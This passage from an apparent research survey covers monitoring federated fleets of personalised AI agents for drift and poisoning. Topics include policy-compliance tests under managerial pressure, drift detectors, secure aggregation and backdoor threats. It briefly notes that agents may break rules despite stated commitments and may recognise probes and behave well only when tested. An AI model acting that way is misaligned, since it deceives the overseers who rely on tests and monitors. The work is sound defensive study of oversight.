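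The researchers used 96 workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields. In one, a manager presses the agent to skip a required check. They first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Then they presented the scenario, let the agent choose an action, and challenged its choice. Another language model judged whether the final choice followed the policy. They ran each scenario five times for each of three models under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs.

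Gemma followed the policy in 97.1% of baseline runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Reloading the same agent changed these rates by at most 0.8 percentage points.

| Models exchanged | Difference in compliance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Kang and colleagues count the top two rows as drift. The evidence for the exchange between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak, because its interval barely excludes zero and they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The confidence interval for DeepSeek's own reload difference ran from −2.9 to 3.1 points, which includes a difference of 2.5.

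GLM and DeepSeek each broke the policy in about 6% of runs, but these averages don't show whether they broke the same rules. An operator should also compare their results for each scenario.

Asking the agents about their intentions was useless as a test, because all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including those where they later broke the rules. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two models. The reminder about identity had no clear effect on any model.

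A federated system replaces the shared model after every round, while an agent's memories may stay on the client. Researchers could use Kang and colleagues' protocol to test whether the agent still follows its rules after an update. However, Kang and colleagues swapped models from different companies, which is a much larger change than one round of training.

### What changed in long coding sessions

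*CONTEXTECHO* measures changes in behaviour that occur while the model itself stays the same. Ding, Yu and colleagues saved the context at 12 points in a coding session of 9,643 agent steps and gave it to 23 models from ten organisations. They asked each model questions such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

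Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the expected style of an assistant. On the main set of five questions, the scores of 17 of the 23 models differed by at least 0.30 points between the real session and the filler. For example, one model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the coding session. The changes mostly affected tone and stated preferences. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, the models still identified themselves correctly as AI assistants.

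Coding tools often compress a long conversation into a summary to save space. This compression didn't reliably reset the drift in style or make it worse. Across 169 compressions, the average gap changed by −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 range that Ding and colleagues had chosen in advance as no meaningful change.

The drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects, so the cause seems to be having real coding work in the context rather than the agent's particular history. This is a different problem from an agent that slowly changes over months.

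The size of the effect is uncertain. In the larger study, the average gap was 0.165 points by the main judge's scores, but five judge models disagreed even on whether the average was positive or negative. They agreed more on which models drifted most. An operator should therefore keep the same judge throughout and check some of its scores by other means.

Ding and colleagues asked models for a single computer command with no introduction or formatting. After a coding session, four Anthropic models broke this format more often, and several models from other companies wrote much longer answers. But the session also helped models continue the same coding task, because it contained file names and other useful details. A change in style is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become worse at its job.

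### A projected fall in task success

*Agent Drift* uses a simulation of 847 multi-agent workflows, not observations of working agents, to project that task success would fall from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative fall of 42%. Drift speeds up over time in the simulation, whereas the coding sessions showed an early change followed by a slight decline.

The paper's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measurements in four groups. Response consistency has a weight of 0.30, tool use 0.25, coordination between agents 0.25, and behavioural boundaries 0.20. The boundaries group covers answer length, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. Each measurement ranges from 0 to 1, and the system reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

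An agent that scored zero for boundaries and perfectly in the other groups would have an index of 0.80, so it would never trigger an alarm. An operator who uses such an index should also set a separate limit for each serious failure.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) also relies on simulated behaviour. Its monitor flagged all seven agents with added drift and none of the ten others. The drifting agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect small changes.

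### Scoring the request instead of the response

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a drift detector for coding agents that works without access to a model's weights. It compares each user request with short descriptions of good and bad working habits, called anchors. One bad anchor, for example, describes assuming that a program works because the system lists it as active. The score is

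drift score = mean similarity to the three closest good anchors − mean similarity to the three closest bad anchors

This version gives all anchors equal weight, as the system does by default. If the two means are 0.58 and 0.63, the score is −0.05. That is below the threshold of −0.032, so the system adds a warning to the agent's context.

The paper's abstract reports an AUC of 0.83 on held-out requests from real coding sessions, but its evaluation section describes how Wang built this test set and leaves the results for later publication. The more detailed results come from 100 requests that Wang wrote. The AUC on these rose from 0.84 to 0.92 after Wang added ten anchors based on the detector's mistakes. The higher figure is too optimistic because the same requests were used to improve the detector and to test it.

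The score depends only on the user's request, so the same request would get the same score even if the agent's model changed. Even an accurate score would therefore not directly measure behavioural drift, and the system is better described as a warning about risky requests. In a test with six models and 20 requests, the average behaviour score rose only from 0.830 to 0.840 with the warnings, a difference that could easily be chance. The warnings did make the models less likely to invent past agreements.

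### Single agents and fleets

| Study | What it follows | Comparison with own past | Comparison with other agents | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leshin and colleagues | commercial model services | yes | yes | no |
| Kang and colleagues | single agents given a new model | yes | no | no |
| Ding and colleagues | single coding sessions | yes | no | no |
| Wang | requests to single coding agents | no | no | no |
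| *Agent Drift* | simulated teams of agents | yes | no | no |
| Bridgeford and Helm | 99 agents with different sources | yes | yes | no |
| *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* | ten image classifiers | no | yes | yes |

Bridgeford and Helm (2025) ran the closest test on a fleet of language agents in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*. They built 99 agents that answered as members of the US Congress. All used the same language model, but each drew on one politician's Twitter posts. They recreated the agents at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, adding the posts available by each date, and asked every question 25 times.

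One study averaged the embeddings of each agent's answers on each date and calculated the distance between every pair of averages. It then placed all the agents on one map that preserved these distances as well as possible. To test one agent, the study shuffled that agent's answers between two dates and recalculated how far the agent had moved. To test a group, it randomly swapped the two dates for each agent, which took much less computing.

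The three sets of questions covered public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate. The largest shifts on public health came around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The pattern was weaker for politics and absent for sweets. A general change in the software or in writing style should have affected all three sets, so the control questions make the pandemic a more convincing explanation.

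In simulations, the test for single agents had a false positive rate of 5–10%, although its target was 5%. Averaging the answers also hides some changes. If an agent switches from moderate answers to alternating between opposite extremes, its average may stay the same. An MMD test with a suitable kernel could detect this change.

These agents had different sources but no personalised weights, and they did not take part in federated training. Bridgeford and Helm also leave open how to tell normal from abnormal change in agents with memory. They suggest first measuring each agent's usual rate of change and then looking for departures from it.

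The closest federated study, *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, runs 128 shared images through each client's model and the global model. For each pair of images, it calculates the share of neurons that are either on for both or off for both. It then measures how much each client's results differ from the global model's, a comparison that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Among ten clients, the one that stood out had noisy, rotated or blurred images. The method requires the server to have each client's complete model, and the study didn't include language agents.

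No published work appears to test behavioural drift in a federated fleet of personalised language agents. Methods for single agents and model services are promising, but nobody has measured how often they would confuse a fault with a user's new preferences in such a fleet.

### What probes miss and what they reveal

The chance that the probes miss a fault depends partly on how rare it is. If a fault affects 1% of tasks and the operator chooses 200 tasks at random, there is a 13% chance that none of them is affected. If it affects 0.1% of tasks, the chance is 82%. Even an affected task may not show the fault in every run. Bridgeford and Helm note that there is no established way to decide when a set of questions is broad enough.

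Hidden triggers are harder still, as the earlier experiments with backdoored adapters showed, and repeating the same clean probes only reduces the noise.

An agent or service might also recognise the probes and behave well only during the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Changing the prompts regularly would make them harder to recognise, but the old results would then no longer provide a baseline. An operator could solve this by saving a copy of each agent, including its memory, and running the new prompts on both the copy and the current version.

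Ordinary conversations could cover situations that the probes miss. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose measuring how strongly each message shapes the next, but they have not tested whether this detects faults. Collecting conversations also undermines the main reason for using federated learning. For *CONTEXTECHO*, 29 people donated sessions with written consent, and the researchers used software and some human checks to remove identifying details. This would be much harder to do for continuous monitoring.

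Artificial probes are safer, but a personalised agent's answers to them can still reveal its user's habits, illnesses or plans. More detailed outputs carry further risks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that others have used log probabilities to reconstruct a model's prompt, which for a personal agent might include private memories.

The client could keep its answers on the device, compare them there with its earlier answers, and report only the p-value. The server could also send each client the fleet's average profile so that the client can calculate its distance from it. These designs reveal much less, but they are better suited to finding accidental drift than to catching a malicious client, which could report false results.

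## Evidence from deployed systems

Google, Apple and Meta have trained models on very large numbers of phones and published detailed accounts of how the systems work. These accounts mostly cover privacy, speed and reliability. They describe how a server checks that a device is genuine and that training runs properly, but give much less detail on how it could recognise a harmful update. In some of these systems, the server can't inspect individual updates because it receives only their sum.

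### What operators disclose

The table gives the published figures for four systems at the time of each account.

| System | Devices | Taking part at once | Can the server read a single update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | about 10 million active per day | a few hundred per round | only in memory, and not under secure aggregation |
| Gboard language models, 2023 | 0.8 to 16.6 million per model | at least 6,500 per round | not for the two models trained with secure aggregation |
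| Apple, 2021 | thousands in one news-tuning step | varies by task | yes, in memory, after the phone adds noise |
| Meta, 2021 | nearly 100 million | 130 to 2,600 in tests | no |

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system. The server picks eligible phones at random and invites 30% more than it needs, because 6–10% drop out and others are too slow. The phones take part anonymously, so the server can't keep a record of each user. Instead, it relies on attestation, an Android mechanism that helps confirm that the phone and app are genuine.

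Apple also requires attestation, and its users have to opt in. Microsoft's *Project Florida* (2023) requests a certificate from each device describing its hardware, software and configuration. Attestation makes it harder to run thousands of fake clients, but a genuine phone that holds poisoned text would pass. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a threat they don't address, that content farms could steer a model using ordinary phones.

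Gboard's settings would also defeat most detectors that use a client's history. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) reports that, to protect privacy, each phone waits two to six days before it can take part again. Across 13 training runs for next-word prediction, the most active phone in each run took part two to eight times. A detector like FedMAST, whose shape test needs five appearances, would hardly have begun testing before training ended, even if the server could recognise returning phones.

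Apple's server could in principle compare updates within a round. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) reports that phones encrypt their updates and the server decrypts them in memory to average them. But the server also removes user and device identifiers, so it cannot follow a client over time. The number of updates in a round is another obstacle. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports good results with 5,000 to 10,000 devices per round in simulations for a later Apple model that chooses which app should handle a request. Comparing every pair of 10,000 updates takes about 50 million comparisons.

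*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes an asynchronous mode of Meta's system that has no rounds. Each phone reports as soon as it finishes, which made training about five times faster. The server may therefore combine updates that started from different versions of the model. A detector would have to allow for this, since an honest update from a slow phone could look unusual because it is old. Discarding slow phones instead can make the model worse. When Meta did so in its synchronous mode, perplexity rose by 53% for clients at the 99th percentile, because slow phones often held the most data.

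Apple's speech recognition shows how an operator can check behaviour without inspecting updates. Each phone builds a personal vocabulary from sources such as the user's contacts, and about 30 shared settings control how it does this. Phones report only estimated error rates for different settings. Apple also had people transcribe a random sample of anonymised requests. Among 1,504 requests that used a personal vocabulary, the share of wrong words fell from 24.4% to 20.1%. This is good evidence that personalisation helps on average, but it would not reveal that recognition had worsened on one user's phone.

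### Why the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence

Google's engineers log errors, memory use and the stages of training that each phone completes, and automatic monitors raise an alert when these figures change substantially. Bonawitz and colleagues give two examples of faults, rather than attacks, that they found this way: phones were training when they shouldn't have been, and more phones were dropping out than expected.

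The public record doesn't give a usable estimate of how often poisoning happens, because an operator that reports none may have missed an attack or kept it private. Monitors for crashes and dropouts would not detect a well-formed update that contains a backdoor. Google also tests each finished model on live users before releasing it, which should catch a large loss of accuracy. A small loss is harder to recognise because the operator doesn't know how accurate the model would have been without the attack. Secure aggregation and the deletion of individual updates also remove evidence that investigators could have used later.

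### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation lets clients add random masks to their updates that cancel in the total. In the earlier example with three clients, the updates to the first weight were 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0, or 4, 2 and −10 in tenths. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12.

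| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +37 and +58 | 99 |
| B | 2 | −37 and +71 | 36 |
| C | −10 | −58 and −71 | 61 |

The server adds 99, 36 and 61 to get 196, which wraps around to 96. This stands for −4, the correct total. The server can't infer anything from the individual numbers, because with different masks C could have sent any number from 0 to 99.

Real protocols also have to handle clients that drop out after others have added masks meant to cancel with theirs. In Google's protocol, clients set up shared secrets before uploading their masked updates. The remaining clients then reveal enough of the secrets for the server to remove the masks that didn't cancel.

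If the three updates had been −2, −1 and −1, the total would also have been −4. A distance-based detector might flag C in the first case and nobody in the second, but the server can't distinguish the two cases. The same problem affects Krum, the median, FoolsGold and FLDetector, which all need individual updates. The server can still measure the length of the total, test the combined model on trusted examples, or look for changes in the model's behaviour. These tests may show that something is wrong, but not which client caused it.

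Secure aggregation can also weaken limits on the length of each update. Gboard uses such a limit, and its server adds noise to the total. With the settings Xu and colleagues report for British English, the maximum length is 5, so a phone that applies the limit can move the average of 6,500 updates by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. In the published algorithm, however, the phone shortens its own update. A compromised phone could skip this step, and under secure aggregation the server couldn't check the update's length.

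### Four ways to check hidden updates

A client can publish a commitment to each number in its update, which hides the number but prevents the client from changing it later. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the update's length (its norm) is within a limit and reveals nothing else about the update. RoFL and EIFFeL take this general approach to checking hidden updates. A length limit helps against enlarged updates, but a backdoor update of ordinary length would still pass.

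Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, include a similar proof as an optional part of their protocol. Each client proves that its numbers lie in an allowed range and that it has scaled the update correctly. Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that checking these proofs could take significant time with many clients. With these proofs, the server doesn't have to trust the clients to obey the limit, but everyone has to trust the cryptography and its implementation.

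**Verifiable filtering.** The main protocol from Lesaignoux and colleagues addresses a different problem, a dishonest server. The server compares each update with the average direction, excludes those whose cosine similarity to it is below a threshold, and averages the rest. It then publishes proofs that it did all three steps correctly on the clients' committed updates. Clients and outside auditors can check the proofs without reading the updates.

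Tests of the filter used 20 or 30 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. Averaged over six attacks and three datasets, the filter lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without an attack. Median aggregation lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1. An earlier filter from the same researchers, which is too complex to verify efficiently, lost 1.8, so making the filter verifiable lowered accuracy by about one point. On handwritten characters, the verifiable filter classified every client correctly under five of the attacks. Under the sixth, it classified 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were.

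Generating and checking the proofs took minutes, and storing them took hundreds of megabytes. That may be acceptable for hospitals that combine models once a day, but not for millions of phones. The server also still reads every update, so clients have to trust it with their privacy. The detector from Han and colleagues checks only one layer, partly because proofs take so much time and storage.

A valid proof shows that the server applied the rule but doesn't show that the rule was fair. The threshold is public, but the protocol hides which clients the server excluded, even from those clients. This gives attackers less feedback for crafting updates close to the threshold, but a hospital that the filter wrongly excluded couldn't learn this from the proof. For LoRA adapters, a filter that compares raw factors could also give a misleading result, and the server could still prove that it had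 calculated that result correctly.

**Trusted hardware.** A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. Clients could send it their encrypted updates, and it could in principle run any of the detectors and release only the combined model. Huba and colleagues measured how long it takes to move one 20-megabyte model into such hardware. From this they estimated that the transfer would take about 0.65 seconds for 100 clients and 6.5 seconds for 1,000, not counting any computation on the updates. A system with rounds of two or three minutes, like Google's in 2019, could probably tolerate this delay, but Meta's asynchronous system updates its model much more often.

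Meta sends the trusted hardware only a 16-byte seed for each client's mask. The ordinary server adds up the masked updates, and the trusted hardware calculates the total mask to subtract from the sum. This protects privacy efficiently, but no part of the system ever has an unmasked individual update to inspect. To run a detector, the trusted hardware would need the full updates.

Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, expected trusted hardware to play a larger role in future features. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, describe a design in which phones release their data only to programs they have approved in advance. Such a program could include a detector. Users would then have to trust the hardware maker, the published code and the people who review it. Daly and colleagues warn that hardware bugs or side channels,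 such as patterns in memory use, could still expose private data.

Secure aggregation takes much more computation as groups grow, so Google's 2019 system ran it separately on groups of up to a few hundred phones and then added the group totals without further protection. A server could compare these totals to look for an unusual group with almost no extra computation. But averaging hides individual attackers. In a group of 100, a client that deviates by ten times the ordinary spread between clients shifts the group's average by a tenth of that spread, which is about as much as the averages of honest groups vary.

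If 1% of clients are malicious, about 63% of groups of 100 contain at least one, so discarding every affected group would waste most of the honest data. Smaller groups make detection easier but protect privacy less. Clients also have to trust the server not to fill a group with fake members. In the example with three clients, a server that controlled A and B could subtract their updates from the total to get C's. Daly and colleagues describe defending against such attacks at scale as an open problem.

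| Method | What it can check | Cost | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a bound | length or range of each update | grows with clients and model size | the cryptography |
| Verifiable filtering | that the server applied its filter correctly | minutes and hundreds of megabytes | the server, with every update |
| Trusted hardware | potentially any property of an update | about 6.5 seconds to load 1,000 updates of 20 megabytes | the hardware maker and the approved code |
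| Group sums | whether a whole group looks unusual | very little | the server, not to invent clients |

All of these methods still need a good detector. Verifiable filtering is the most practical option for a few organisations that already trust the server with their updates. Trusted hardware is more promising for phones because it could support detailed checks without showing the operator each update.

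### How serious is poisoning in production?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers had greatly exaggerated the threat to deployed systems. Earlier studies often assumed that an attacker controlled a quarter of all clients, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, thought a realistic limit was 0.1% of clients for attackers who only change a phone's data and 0.01% for those who break into the phone and alter its updates. They based these limits on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not on measured attacks.

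The table shows accuracy under plain averaging at these limits. All the attacks were untargeted.

| Data | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% with poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues are too generous in calling plain averaging highly robust on the basis of these results. Accuracy on handwriting fell by ten points, and elsewhere they describe a fall of three to seven points as significant for a production system. Their case for simple defences is much stronger. Even with 1% of clients malicious, robust rules kept the loss of accuracy below one point in most settings, and limiting the length of updates worked about as well as more complicated methods.

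The percentages are also easier to reach in a small population. Xu and colleagues estimated that the Portuguese Gboard model for Portugal had a population of about 830,000 phones, 0.01% of which is 83. At Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of about $25 per phone, those 83 would cost roughly $2,100. The attacker would still have to get past attestation and keep the altered software working. On average, fewer than one of the 83 would take part in a round of 6,500 phones, so limiting the length of each update would leave them little influence if the server could enforce the limit.

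Later work has supported the argument as it applies to untargeted attacks on very large systems. Khan and colleagues' simulation with Stack Overflow users also found no measurable effect when a small share of users was malicious. Gboard has since limited the length of the updates used to train all its next-word neural networks, although it did so for privacy reasons.

But the original analysis didn't test backdoors, and it assumed that an attacker has to compromise clients. In later experiments on language models, Zhao and colleagues implanted a backdoor through clients that followed the protocol but trained on contaminated text. For systems that link organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect. They also argued that contracts and professional maintenance make poisoned updates unlikely. Contracts may deter a hospital from attacking its partners, but they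 don't prevent scanner faults or password theft.

### Nine real alarms and 100 false ones

If harmful drift is rare, most alarms will be false even when the test is good. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, ten of which have drifted, and its test detects 90% of drifted agents with a false positive rate of 1%. The test will flag 10 × 0.9 = 9 drifted agents and 9,990 × 0.01, or about 100, unchanged ones, so only 9 of about 109 alarms, or 8%, are real.

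Running the test again on the flagged agents may help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what caused the false alarms.

| Procedure | Drifted agents flagged | Unchanged agents flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Second test, errors independent | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Second test, half the false alarms have a lasting cause | 8.1 | 50.5 | 14% |

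A second test removes almost all the false alarms if they came from chance variation between runs, but an agent that failed because its user has unusual, legitimate preferences will probably fail again. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as the agent's record of requested changes or a comparison with a saved copy. Requiring two positive results also means missing about one more drifted agent.

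Repeating the first test without a second stage increases the number of false alarms. With weekly tests, the operator would have to investigate about 5,200 false alarms a year, compared with 52 if each alarm had to be independently confirmed first.

Staged checks also save computing power, because the operator can run a short, sensitive test on every agent and a full behavioural profile only on those it flags. If the short test catches 99% of drifted agents but also flags 5% of the others, about 510 agents need a full profile. At 200 runs per profile, this takes about 102,000 runs, compared with two million for the whole fleet. The second stage can't recover any drifted agent that the first one missed, so the first test should flag doubtful cases too.

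### Responses that can be undone

When most alarms are false, permanently removing every flagged agent would exclude far more honest users than faulty agents. A temporary response does less harm if the alarm is false. The server could reduce a flagged agent's weight in the average to a fifth while it investigates. With the single test above, this would lower the ten drifted agents' total influence from 10 to 2.8, counting each normal agent as 1. The honest fleet would lose only 0.8% of its influence.

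But only the 100 wrongly flagged agents would bear the loss, and they could be the same ones each time. An operator should therefore schedule a new check and record how often each agent is flagged. Down-weighting may also be too weak against a backdoor, which can survive even when only some malicious updates get through.

Quarantine, as in the example of the hospital with a new scanner, is safer in that case. It protects other users but doesn't repair the agent, which may still act wrongly for its own user. A purchasing agent that starts paying doubtful invoices should also have to ask a person before it pays, or return to an earlier saved version. Its owner needs to know about the restriction and be able to explain a legitimate change.

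These responses require the server to identify which client to restrict. In an anonymous phone system with secure aggregation, the server can't remove one client's contribution once it has been added to the total. It can discard the whole round, go back to an earlier model, or refuse to release the new one. Google's practice of testing a finished model before release makes these options easier, because phones don't use the model for predictions while it is still in training. Going back to an earlier model also discards the honest updates made since it was saved, so frequent checkpoints reduce the number lost to a false alarm.
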